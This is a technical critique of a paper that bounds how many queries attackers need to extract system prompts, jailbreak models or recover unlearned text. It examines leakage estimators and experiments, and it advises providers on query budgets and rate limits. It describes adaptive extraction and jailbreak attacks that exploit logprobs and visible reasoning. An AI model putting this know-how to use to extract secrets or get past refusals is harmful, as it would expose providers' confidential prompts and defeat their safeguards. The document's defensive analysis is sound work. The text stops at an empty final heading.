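No constant factor relates the divergence to the mutual information, although the paper also says they differ by a factor between 1 and 2. When a reply settles the question, the mutual information is 1 bit and the divergence is infinite. The fuller proof in the appendix avoids the comparison by defining the mutual information as the average log-likelihood ratio, so the paper uses the same name for two different quantities.

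The sequential test still finishes within about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries on average, as the paper's second theorem claims, if the replies are independent and the target is a yes/no question with even odds. This is because the divergence $D(p_1\|p_0)$ is always at least twice the mutual information $I$. The average in the correct identity is smallest when the reference point is *m*, and using $p_0$ instead gives exactly half of $D(p_1\|p_0)$. The published figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of queries a competent attacker needs than to a lower limit, and the attacker in the example will almost certainly have finished by 920 queries.

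The formula is a fair estimate for an attacker who must choose the number of queries in advance, provided hints are weak and ε is very small. At a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,760 queries, but a majority vote needs only about 2,240 of the weak hints, so the formula does not give a minimum.

A provider can also get a true minimum that rises with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, by using the divergence instead of the mutual information. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest divergence between the "yes" and "no" replies that any query can produce. Over *N* queries the divergences add up to at most $N D_{\max}$, and the attacker's final answer can't separate the two cases better than the replies do. If the attacker must be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, then

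$$N \ge \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D_{\max}}$$

which also holds for the average number of queries. In the example it gives 224, the same as Wald's test, so it can't be improved there. Its weakness is that one query with a reply that is possible under "yes" and impossible under "no" makes $D_{\max}$ infinite and the minimum zero. A chatbot that might print its system prompt has such a query.

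### Secrets with many possible values

A whole system prompt has far more than two possible values, and here the paper is on firmer ground. For *K* equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

This bound follows from the general bound above by rounding *h*(ε) up to 1 and *K* − 1 up to *K*, so it holds wherever the general bound does. It is useless for a yes/no target because the numerator is negative.

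They also point out, correctly, that if *K* is large enough, the numerator is bigger than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so the shorter formula also holds. At ε = 0.01, this requires at least 211 equally likely values. But there is no reason to prefer the shorter formula, because it ignores most of the protection that a large secret provides. For a secret of 1,000 bits, the longer formula gives 989/*I* queries and the shorter one gives 6.64/*I*, about 149 times fewer. A provider that used the shorter formula for every target would be too strict with customers when the secret is a long text and too lenient with attackers when it is a single fact.

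Their derivation for many values contains another slip. They assume that the replies are independent given the target and conclude that *N* replies carry exactly *N* times the information in one. By that reasoning, two replies that each reveal the same 1-bit secret would carry 2 bits about it. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the correct rule, that the total is at most the sum of the information in each reply. The slip is harmless because a lower bound on queries needs only this upper limit.

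For a numerical target such as a model parameter, the attacker only has to get close. Duchi extended Fano's inequality to cover guesses within a given distance of the truth. In Kaneko and Baldwin's version, the value could be anywhere in a known range with equal probability, and the attacker wants to be within a distance δ of it:

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(\text{range}/\delta)-\log_2 e}{I}$$

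If δ is fixed at a thousandth of the range, the numerator rises only from 8.42 bits at ε = 0.01 to 8.52 bits at ε of one in a million, and it can't go any higher. The paper is therefore wrong to claim that the numerator grows like $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ when ε shrinks and δ stays fixed. The claim would hold if the attacker demanded more precision and more certainty at the same rate, and the appendix does set δ equal to ε times the range. A provider would do better to choose δ and ε separately, since the precision that makes a stolen parameter useful has nothing to do with how often the attacker is willing to fail.

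### Leakage grows as the attacker learns

All the bounds here that divide by mutual information assume that no reply adds more than the maximum leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin take that maximum over every query the attacker could send, but they calculate it from the attacker's beliefs before the attack begins. The same query can reveal much more as the attacker learns from earlier replies.

For example, a chatbot might hold a 20-bit access code and give it to anyone who names the right one of 16 internal projects. It also answers yes/no questions about the project. The attacker knows neither the project nor the code, so the target has 24 bits, 4 for the project and 20 for the code. A yes/no question leaks at most 1 bit. Naming a project at random has a 1 in 16 chance of revealing all 24 bits and otherwise only rules out one project, so it leaks 1.59 bits on average. By the paper's definition,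 the maximum leakage is 1.59 bits, and the formula for many values gives a minimum of 15 queries at ε = 0.01.

The attacker needs only five queries. Four yes/no questions identify the project, and a fifth query naming it produces the code. That fifth query leaks 20 bits, although it would have leaked 1.59 bits on average if asked first.

Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, prove a version that avoids this problem. Their subject is an AI agent's hidden instructions and files, which they call a skill, and the attacker has to identify the right one among *M* equally likely candidates. They define the maximum leakage *C* as the most that one query can reveal under any belief the attacker might hold, after any history of earlier replies. In bits, the chance of a wrong answer after *B* queries is then at least

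$$1-\frac{BC+1}{\log_2 M}$$

Solving for *B* gives the same formula as before for many values, with *C* in place of *I*.

The attacker picks each query using only the earlier replies and some private randomness, so the choice reveals nothing new about the secret. Each reply adds at most *C* bits, because *C* bounds the leakage for any belief the attacker could have formed by then. By the chain rule, *B* replies reveal at most *BC* bits in total, and Fano's inequality converts this limit into a minimum number of queries. If the attacker stops early, the same argument holds with blank replies for the unused queries.

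In the example of the 16 projects, *C* is 20 bits, and the minimum falls from 15 queries to two. This bound is correct but not very informative. *C* is a maximum over every possible belief, including that of an attacker who is one query away from the secret, so using it means treating every query, even the first, as if it leaked as much as that attacker's next query.

A provider also has to find *C*, and an estimate from tests isn't enough, because the bound fails if some untested query leaks more than the estimate. Tsai and colleagues don't claim that their bound restricts an attacker at the budgets they consider, 43 and 96 queries, since that would require a proven upper limit on *C*. The bound is also an average over the candidate secrets, so it doesn't protect every secret equally.

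The reply format sets one provable limit on leakage per query. A service that returns only "approved" or "rejected" can't leak more than 1 bit per query, whatever the attacker believes, so the bound applies with *C* = 1. A 300-token free-text reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry almost 5,000 bits, enough to print a short system prompt in full. That limit is too high to be useful for a chatbot, so any useful limit is an estimate.

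Attackers also benefit from adapting their queries when each query can leak at most 1 bit. Tsai and colleagues consider a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, where each reply reveals only whether a number the attacker chose is above or below it. With ten queries, an attacker who halves the remaining interval each time can locate the cutoff to within 1/2,048. An attacker who fixes all ten numbers in advance may be off by 1/22 or more, because most of the replies are predictable from the others. A provider therefore can't treat the leakage it measures with a fixed list of test queries as the most an attacker could get.

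### A hidden fact or a property of the reply

A more basic problem with applying the theorem to refusals is that the proof assumes the target is a fixed value that exists before the first query and influences every reply. But Kaneko and Baldwin define the target as something computed from the model's reply, such as whether the reply is harmful. The proof applies to a system prompt but not to harmfulness, because each reply has its own harmfulness value and there is no single hidden fact for the attacker to learn.

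Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 90% of the time. The reply shows whether the attempt worked, so it leaks *h*(0.9), or 0.47 bits, about success. The published formula then gives a minimum of about 14 queries at ε = 0.01, but two are enough, since two independent attempts both fail only 1% of the time. If the chance of success is one in 10,000, the formula gives about 4,500 queries, a tenth of the 46,000 in the earlier table of success probabilities. The formula's result can therefore be too high or too low, and correcting the proof wouldn't fix this.

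The same ambiguity affects system prompts. In their experiments, Kaneko and Baldwin estimate how much information the reply reveals about a label for whether the attack succeeded. That label can hold at most 1 bit, while the prompt may hold thousands. The formula for a secret with many values requires leakage about the secret, so a provider can't use leakage about the label in it.

### The published record

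Kaneko and Baldwin stand by the theorem in the conference version, answering "Yes" in the required NeurIPS checklist to whether each theoretical result has a complete and correct proof. MBZUAI reports that the conference chose the paper as a Spotlight. Its account repeats the formula and adds that the sequential test matches it "up to lower-order terms". Kaneko told the university that they were most surprised to be able to set lower bounds for arbitrary targets in a single framework.

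They also report that no adaptive attack in their experiments needed fewer queries than the formula gives. This can't make the proof valid, since one counterexample refutes a minimum, but it raises the question of what the experiments measured.

The result seems to have no published correction as of October 2026, and other researchers have started to rely on it. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula unchanged to analyse the efficiency of its attack.

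A provider that can't eliminate leakage still gains from reducing it, because the number of queries an attack needs rises roughly in proportion. If the weak hint is right 51% of the time instead of 55%, the leakage falls by a factor of 25, and the sequential test takes about 5,600 queries on average instead of 224, which is also a factor of 25. If nothing leaks about an even yes/no secret, the attacker stays at 50% however many queries they send. The paper and the university's account could mislead a provider on this point. Both describe a sudden change in the number of queries needed, which grows like 1/ε when almost nothing leaks and falls to log(1/ε) as soon as a little does, but neither theorem contains such a jump. (The abstract calls the first regime "quadratic", which doesn't match 1/ε either.)

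## Estimating how much each reply leaks

To use a bound that divides by leakage, a provider needs a figure for the leakage. It can calculate this by hand for a hint with two possible values. But a 300-token reply can take far more forms than a provider could observe, so the provider can't count how often each form appears with and without the secret. It has to estimate leakage from a sample. Kaneko and Baldwin do this by training a small neural network to recognise which replies belong with which secrets.

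### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

Suppose a shop wants to know how much its chatbot's replies leak about whether the system prompt contains a discount rule. It runs the chatbot many times, half with the rule and half without, and pairs each reply with a label for the version that produced it. It then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels among the replies, which breaks any connection between the two. If the replies leak nothing, the shuffled pairs look like the true ones. The more the replies leak, the easier it is to tell the two sets apart.

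The network that tells them apart is called a critic. It takes a reply *z* and a label *t* and returns a score $f(z,t)$. The ideal score is the logarithm of how much more common the pair is among true pairs than among shuffled ones:

$$f^*(z,t)=\ln\frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}$$

The mutual information is the average of this score over the true pairs. A trained critic only approximates the score, and one that gave every pair a high score would make the leak look huge. The estimators therefore subtract a penalty for high scores on shuffled pairs.

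Kaneko and Baldwin use three estimators, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive within one framework. MINE, short for mutual information neural estimator, is

$$I_{\text{MINE}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f]-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the pairs. NWJ, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has a different penalty:

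$$I_{\text{NWJ}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f-1}]$$

InfoNCE works on batches of *K* true pairs. It compares each reply's score with its own label against its average score with all *K* labels in the batch:

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(z_i,t_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_i,t_j)}}\right]$$

All three give the answer in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

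A hint that is right 90% of the time agrees with the label in 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones. The ideal score is therefore ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588, when they agree and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.609, when they don't. The average over true pairs is 0.368 nats and MINE's penalty is zero, so the estimate is 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, which is correct. If training stops early and the critic scores the two cases at 0.3 and −0.3, the average over true pairs is 0.24, the penalty is 0.044, and the estimate falls to 0.28 bits. A provider that used this figure would allow nearly twice as many queries as it should.

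Kaneko and Baldwin build their critic on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that analyses text instead of writing it. They add two layers and a small scoring network to RoBERTa and train only those additions. If the signal includes logprobs (the paper calls them logits), they attach those numbers to RoBERTa's internal representation of the text. They train a separate critic for each kind of attack, for 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per step. A full run takes about two hours on one H100 processor, so cost is no obstacle for a provider. A bigger concern is that RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at once. The reasoning of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 is often much longer, and the critic can't detect leaks in the text that doesn't fit.

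### The seven-model experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in their results), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The three tasks were recovering a system prompt, getting a harmful answer (a jailbreak), and recovering articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. For system prompts and articles, an attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 against the original on ROUGE-L, a measure of text similarity. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

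Each attack ran under four disclosure settings: text alone, text with logprobs, text with visible reasoning, and all three together. Two of the three attack methods adapted each query to earlier replies, and the third sent paraphrases regardless of the replies. Every attack stopped at 2,000 queries if it hadn't already succeeded.

With text alone, the attacks needed about a thousand queries. Logprobs cut that to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen. MBZUAI describes the same results as "thousands", "hundreds" and "dozens", and the paper's conclusion gives "thousands" for the median jailbreak. The experiment capped queries at 2,000, so it couldn't have measured a median of several thousand. The paper doesn't explain how it counted attacks that reached the cap.

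It's also unclear which calls to the model count as queries. The paper says one adaptive attack tests every candidate token at each position in a stretch of text. If the candidates were the model's whole vocabulary, the attack would exceed 2,000 queries at the first position. Either the list of candidates was short, or the count leaves out some calls that a provider's rate limit would include.

The main evidence for the theory is the relation between leakage and the number of queries an attack needs. If the two are inversely proportional, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a line with a slope of −1. The adaptive attacks had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models. The fixed attacks had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so their query counts had little to do with the estimated leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin attribute this to fixed attacks making no use of what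 earlier replies reveal.

Those adaptive slopes are very close to −1, but the paper's claim that none differed significantly from −1 is slightly too strong, since its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1 in one task. One such result among about twenty tests is unsurprising. The paper also says it used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks, yet it reports slopes averaged over three tasks for every model. It isn't clear what the average for GPT-4o mini covers, because nobody outside OpenAI could have changed that model's weights to make it unlearn an article.

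### Lower randomness and leakage

Kaneko and Baldwin also made the replies less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, the nucleus sampling threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the threshold, so a lower threshold leaves fewer tokens to choose from. Less random replies leaked less and attacks took more queries, while the slopes stayed near −1. A slope of −1 means that halving the leakage only doubles the queries, although Kaneko and Baldwin call the rise exponential.

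Less randomness can increase leakage for some targets. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two words, and the discount rule raises the probability of the first from 45% to 55%. At a temperature of 1, the choice leaks 0.007 bits about the rule. At 0.3, the two probabilities become about 34% and 66%, and the leakage rises tenfold to 0.076 bits. At zero, the chatbot always picks the likelier word, so randomness no longer hides the difference and one reply reveals whether the rule exists. Low randomness may still make jailbreaks harder, because an attacker who needs one unusual reply gets less variety. A provider therefore has to test the setting against its own target.

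### Whether half a bit fits the query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that revealing reasoning or logprobs adds about 0.5 bits of leakage per query. Their query counts allow a rough check. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage per query, the product of the two is the same in every setting. At an error tolerance of 0.01, their formula gives 6.64 bits for this product. The second column of the table uses 30 for "a few dozen".

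| Signal | Queries | Leakage implied at ε = 0.01 | Most that a success label could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 | 0.007 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Text and logprobs | 100 | 0.066 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Text and reasoning | 30 | 0.22 bits | 0.21 bits |

On these figures, reasoning adds about 0.2 bits and logprobs about 0.06. For a rise of 0.5 bits, the product would have to be about 15 bits for reasoning and about 56 for logprobs, and it can't be both if the attacks follow a single line. A larger product could mean a much lower error tolerance or attacks that needed more queries than the formula's minimum, but the paper doesn't state the error tolerance for the experiment. The half-bit rise fits better with the conclusion's "thousands of queries to tens". A fall from 2,000 queries to 20 would match it if the product were about 10 bits, which means an error tolerance of about one in 1,100.

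The table's last column comes from a separate limit. The experiment measures how much a reply leaks about whether the attack succeeded, and this can't exceed the entropy of the success label. An attack that stops at its first success after 30 queries produces one success in 30 labels, which is an entropy of 0.21 bits per label. A leak of half a bit requires at least 11% of the replies to be successes. So either the estimates come from a set of replies with many more successes than the attacks themselves produced, or the half-bit figure is wrong.

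The success label causes a worse problem for jailbreaks. The moderation classifier determines the label from the text of the reply alone, so logprobs or reasoning can't add information about it. If the estimated leakage went up when the API showed more, either a larger share of the replies succeeded or the label became easier for the critic to infer. Neither change measures how much a reply helps the attacker write the next query, and that help is presumably why attackers want logprobs.

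If the text settles the label, that could also explain some of the slope. Leakage would then equal the entropy in the table's last column, which falls from 0.21 to 0.011 as the number of queries rises from 30 to 1,000. Plotting queries against leakage on logarithmic scales would give a slope of about −1.2 because of how the label is defined, even if the theory were wrong. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same arithmetic should apply to the fixed attacks, and their slopes were nowhere near −1. Settling the question would require knowing which replies went into the leakage estimates.

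The experiment is decent evidence that showing adaptive attackers more signals lets them succeed sooner, at least for these 2024 and 2025 models. A provider shouldn't use the experiment's leakage figures in a formula for a different secret.

### Which way the estimates err

All three estimators are lower bounds on leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin take the largest of the three for each data point "to obtain a conservative estimate". That would be conservative for someone trying to prove that a leak exists, but a provider that underestimates leakage will set its query budget too high.

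Tests on text where the true value is known show errors of this kind. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) compares estimators on pairs of film reviews, using language models' numerical representations of the reviews. With representations from a Llama 3 model and a true value of about 2.1, MINE gave 1.83 and InfoNCE gave 1.64. With a true value of about 0.9, they gave 0.71 and 0.70. With BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, the estimates were 5% to 10% too low. A provider could cover errors of this size with a margin, but replies from a chatbot meant to keep a secret may be much harder for a critic to analyze than film reviews.

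The InfoNCE estimate also can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, *K*. The denominator averages *K* scores, including the reply's score with its own label, so the ratio of that score to the average can't be more than *K*. With 32 pairs per batch, the limit is 5 bits. That is enough for a yes/no label, which carries at most 1 bit, but a whole system prompt can carry far more than 5.

The estimate is too low even when the true value is well under the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that a true value of *D* bits gives at most

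$$D-\log_2\left(\frac{2^{D}-1}{K}+1\right)$$

For a true value of 2 bits, this limit is 1.87 bits at a batch size of 32 and 1.93 at 64. For a true value of 5 bits and a batch size of 32, it is about 4 bits. Ryu and colleagues argue that InfoNCE shouldn't count as an estimator of mutual information. Their replacement adds batches in which no reply has its own label, so the critic has to learn the actual ratio between true and shuffled frequencies. InfoNCE determines that ratio only up to a constant factor. The replacement was the most accurate method in their tests, but its estimate is no longer guaranteed to fall on one particular side of the true value.

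MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but they become very noisy when the leakage is large. The penalty depends on an average of $e^f$, which a few rare pairs can dominate. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic, the variance of NWJ is at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where *I* is the true leakage in nats and *n* the number of shuffled pairs. The same holds for MINE when *n* is large. With 1,000 shuffled pairs and a true leakage of 1 bit, the standard error is at least 0.05 bits, which is tolerable. At 10 bits it is at least 1.5 bits, and at 20 bits it is at least 47, more than twice the quantity being measured.

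Noise can also push an estimate too high. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's formula is a lower bound only when the averages are exact, and that an estimate from a finite sample is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Taking the largest of three noisy estimates makes an overestimate more likely. If the true leakage is zero, the largest will usually be above zero.

A provider can check its estimator with three tests that Song and Ermon propose. First, if the provider shuffles all the labels and repeats the whole procedure, the estimate should be zero, and any other value is the noise level. Second, an estimate for text with logprobs should be no lower than one for the text alone. Third, two independent secrets with independent replies should together leak the sum of what they leak separately. None of the estimators they tried passed all three tests on images. MINE and related estimators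 failed mostly on the third test, when the true value was high.

A provider can also test its critic on data whose mutual information is known. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) describes how to build text datasets with any chosen amount of mutual information, for example by flipping a known share of the labels at random. If the critic estimates 0.3 bits when the true value is 0.5, its estimates for real replies are probably too low as well.

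### Why a sample can't certify a large leak or a small one

A better estimator can't remove all of these limits. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that takes *N* samples, makes no assumptions about how replies and secrets are distributed, and returns a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time. They prove that such a method will almost always return at most

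$$2\ln N+5 \text{ nats}$$

The largest leak that can be certified is 27 bits with 1,000 samples and 47 bits with a million. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original proof that the MINE estimator needs only a manageable number of samples.

For large secrets, they suggest instead measuring how much easier the secret is to predict once the reply is known. If a language model needs 1,200 bits to encode a system prompt on its own but 900 bits when given the chatbot's reply, the estimated leakage is 300 bits. The method can handle such large values because it doesn't guarantee a bound. The estimate may be too high if the model is bad at predicting system prompts in general, or too low if it is bad at using the reply.

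A provider needs a guarantee that leakage is below some level, and no sample of replies can give that without further assumptions. Suppose one reply in 1,000 prints a 1,000-bit system prompt in full and the others reveal nothing. The average leakage is then 1 bit per query. But a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of including none that print the prompt, in which case the estimate would be zero.

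### What a provider can calculate and an outsider can't

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are designed for people who have only samples. A provider also has the model, so it can calculate the probability of any reply under any system prompt and often doesn't need a critic.

For a yes/no target such as the discount rule, the provider writes two system prompts that are identical except for the rule. It generates replies to a query under both, and runs each reply through the model twice to get its probability with the rule, $p_1(z)$, and without it, $p_0(z)$. The leakage is the average of

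$$\log_2\frac{p_t(z)}{\frac12 p_1(z)+\frac12 p_0(z)}$$

where *t* is the version that actually produced the reply. If a reply written under the rule is 1.65 times as likely with the rule as without it, it contributes 0.32 bits. Other replies contribute negative amounts, because some replies point to the wrong answer. The average has no systematic error in either direction. The provider must use the same temperature and truncation as the live service, and a filter that edits replies afterwards changes the signal and therefore the calculation.

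Estimating a small leak accurately still takes many replies. For the hint that is right 55% of the time, each reply contributes either 0.14 or −0.15 bits, and the average is only 0.0072 bits. After 1,000 replies, the standard error is 0.0046 bits, so the estimate could easily be zero or double the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the leakage takes about 40,000 replies.

For a target with many values, Poole and colleagues give a pair of bounds that use the same probabilities. The provider draws *K* system prompts, generates one reply under each, and calculates the probability of every reply under every prompt. The lower bound is the average of

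$$\log_2\frac{p(z_i\mid t_i)}{\frac1K\sum_{j}p(z_i\mid t_j)}$$

and the upper bound is the same except that the average in the denominator leaves out the reply's own prompt. If a reply is four times as likely under its own prompt as under each of seven others, it contributes 1.54 bits to the lower bound and 2 bits to the upper. With 63 others, the contributions are 1.93 and 2. On average the true leakage is between the two bounds.

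The choice of prompts determines what these bounds measure. If the *K* prompts come from a bank, a recipe site and a games company, almost any reply will show which business's prompt produced it, and the leakage will look large even if the replies reveal none of the details worth hiding. The prompts should differ only in the details whose leakage is being measured.

The upper bound fails when the API returns exact logprobs. Two different system prompts almost never produce probabilities that match to many decimal places, so each set of logprobs is impossible under every prompt but its own, and the upper bound is infinite. The lower bound reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$. That value is correct, because someone with a copy of the model and a list of candidate prompts could identify the right one. But mutual information doesn't measure how hard the secret is to work out, and an attacker without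 the model could use only a fraction of that information.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, offer another upper bound:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\ln p(z\mid t)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[\ln p(z\mid t)]$$

CLUB equals the true leakage only when there is no leakage. For the 55% hint it gives 0.0145 bits, twice the correct figure. For the 90% hint it gives 1.27 bits, which is more than a yes/no secret can contain. It can be infinite if some reply is impossible under one of the prompts. CLUB is most useful for weak leaks, where overestimating by a factor of two is acceptable.

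People without access to $p(z\mid t)$ often train a second network to approximate it, and then CLUB may no longer be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues prove that it remains one if the approximation is closer to the distribution of true pairs than to that of shuffled pairs. If it isn't, the error is still smaller than the divergence between the network's probabilities and the real ones. Checking the condition or calculating that divergence requires the real probabilities, so an outside auditor should treat this version as an estimate. A provider can use its own model's probabilities and keep the guarantee.

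### The average and the worst query

An accurate estimate of average leakage can be useless if it averages over the wrong queries. Suppose one query type in a thousand leaks 10 bits about a 20-bit access code, and the rest leak nothing. The average is 0.01 bits per query, so the code looks safe for about 2,000 queries. But an attacker who knows which type leaks can send only that type and recover the code in two queries, if the second reply reveals the other 10 bits.

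Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem uses the query that leaks the most, but their experiment estimates leakage over a collection of queries, as a provider does when it samples customer traffic.

A provider can estimate the worst case by sorting queries into types, measuring the leakage for each type and using the highest figure. The types should include questions about the chatbot's instructions, requests to translate or summarise everything so far, and any attacks its own security testers have found to work. Ordinary traffic is a poor source of such queries, since a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up one in a thousand. Leakage can also rise as the attacker learns, so some tests should start partway through an attack and take the earlier replies into account.

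The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 200 query types all leak the same amount and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01 bits, the highest estimate will be about 0.027 bits above the truth. Measuring the top few types again with fresh replies corrects this. A type that nobody thought to test may still leak more, so even a perfect estimator would give only a lower limit on the worst case.

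Average leakage can also hide how likely an attacker is to recover a secret after a single query. Suppose two services both protect an 80-bit key. The first prints the whole key in one reply out of eight and otherwise reveals nothing. The second reveals the same 10 bits of the key in every reply. Both leak an average of 10 bits on the first query. An attacker with one reply and one guess will get the first service's key about 12.5% of the time, and the second's about once in 10^21 attempts.

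Security researchers have long known about this difference, and many prefer to measure the attacker's chance of a wrong guess, called the Bayes risk. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) estimate it by training a classifier to guess the secret from the output. In one test with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, a method that compared each output to the most similar earlier one needed 333 examples, while simple counting needed 35,016. In another test of the same size, both methods needed about 153,000. Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several estimators because none can be best for every system. A provider worried about a single disastrous reply should report the classifier's success rate alongside the leakage in bits, and treat that rate as a minimum because a real attacker may guess better.

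### What to record

A leakage figure can't support a policy on its own, because the same chatbot can have a different figure for each secret and each kind of query. The table shows an example record for an imaginary shop.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the system prompt contains the discount rule, at even odds |
| Signal | Reply text after filtering, up to 300 tokens, temperature 0.7, no logprobs |
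| Query mix | 5,000 customer questions and 40 types of test attack, measured separately |
| Attacker model | Knows the rest of the prompt and has seen up to 20 earlier replies |
| Interval | Worst query type: 0.031 bits, 95% interval 0.024 to 0.038, from direct calculation |
| Model version | Dated model snapshot, with the versions of the prompt and the filter |

The record should give the method along with the interval, because if the method gives only a lower bound, even the upper end of the interval can be below the true leakage. The shop would start its query budget from 0.038 bits rather than 0.031. The record is no longer valid once the model, the prompt or the filter changes, since a small edit to a system prompt can make the chatbot much more likely to discuss it.

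## Turning an estimate into a query budget and a rate limit

A query budget is the loss a provider can tolerate divided by what each query leaks. If the provider can live with an attacker learning *L* bits about the target, and no query leaks more than *I* bits, the budget is

$$N = \frac{L}{s\,I}$$

where *s* is a safety factor of 1 or more. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the target and decide how much of it an attacker may learn.
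2. Take an upper estimate of the leakage per query, for the signal the API really returns.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.
4. Divide again by a safety factor, to cover leaks that the tests missed.
5. Choose a rate limit that leaves time to react before the budget runs out.
6. Decide what happens when it does run out.

The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in the first step. A provider can easily get that step wrong by using the attacker's standard of success instead of its own.

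### How much loss to tolerate

Suppose the upper estimate of leakage is 0.01 bits per query and the error tolerance ε is 0.01, so the attacker wants to be right 99% of the time. For a yes/no secret at even odds, Fano's inequality gives a floor of 0.919 bits, or about 92 queries. For a 300-bit secret with equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula for secrets with many possible values gives 296 bits, or 29,600 queries. Their headline formula gives 664 queries for both secrets, which is too high by a factor of seven for the first and too low by a factor of about 45 for the second.

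Neither 92 nor 29,600 queries can serve as a budget yet. Stopping an account just short of 92 queries guarantees only that its owner will be wrong more than 1% of the time. For example, a hint that leaks 0.01 bits is right about 56% of the time, but the majority answer from 91 independent hints of that kind is right about 87% of the time, which few providers would consider safe.

The provider should instead choose the highest accuracy it can tolerate in an attacker and put that into the same formula. For the yes/no secret:

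| Highest accuracy tolerated | Bits the attacker may learn | Queries at 0.01 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.919 | 91 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 53 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 2 |

A query budget can do little to protect a single fact unless each query leaks only a tiny amount. To limit an attacker's chance of guessing a yes/no secret to 60% over 1,000 queries, the provider would need to keep leakage below 0.00003 bits per query. Kaneko and Baldwin write that keeping leakage below one bit per query forces attackers to send many queries, but at half a bit per query, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only two queries to learn a yes/no secret.

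For the 300-bit secret, the formula doesn't account for partial recovery. Suppose a system prompt contains 30 independent details, each with 1,024 equally likely values, or 10 bits. An attacker who sends 29,000 queries could learn 29 of the details exactly and still have only a one in 1,024 chance of guessing the last, so the attack would fail by the formula's standard. A provider that cares about the individual details should cap the total number of bits leaked. If it can tolerate losing three details, the cap is 30 bits and the budget is 3,000 queries.

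The cap limits only the average leakage, so, as with the 80-bit key, there can still be a chance of losing everything at once. A chatbot that prints the whole secret in one reply out of 30,000 and otherwise reveals nothing also leaks 0.01 bits per query on average, but after 3,000 queries there is a 9.5% chance that the attacker has all 300 bits. Fano's inequality can be used to limit this chance. To keep it to at most 1%, the inequality allows 2.92 bits of leakage, or 292 queries, after which this chatbot would have an almost 1% chance of having printed the secret.

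The provider can return to a budget of 3,000 queries only by showing separately, with the success-probability calculation, that full disclosure is rare enough. Showing that the risk is at most 1% over 3,000 queries takes about 900,000 test replies with no full disclosure. The provider should then use the smaller of the two budgets.

### The safety factor and the rate limit

The upper estimate already allows for sampling noise, so the safety factor should cover only what the interval leaves out, mainly types of query that nobody tested. There's no formula for the factor, but the provider's own testing history is a reasonable guide. If the last round of security tests found a query type that leaked twice as much as the previous worst, the factor should be at least 2. A factor of 3 cuts the example budget from 3,000 queries to 1,000.

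The rate limit depends on how quickly the provider can react. Suppose it takes two days to review an account, and the limit is 100 queries a day. The account can send another 200 queries during the review, so the alert has to come at 800 queries to keep the total within 1,000. If the limit were 50 a day, the alert could come at 900. Limits that reset at midnight need a slightly larger margin, since an account can send one day's allowance just before the reset and the next day's just after.

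Without a query budget, a limit of 100 queries a day only delays an attacker, who reaches 3,000 queries on day 30 and 29,600 on day 296. MBZUAI advises providers to compensate with rate limits when they must reveal extra signal. Halving the daily limit slows an attack but doesn't change the number of queries it needs.

### What refills a budget

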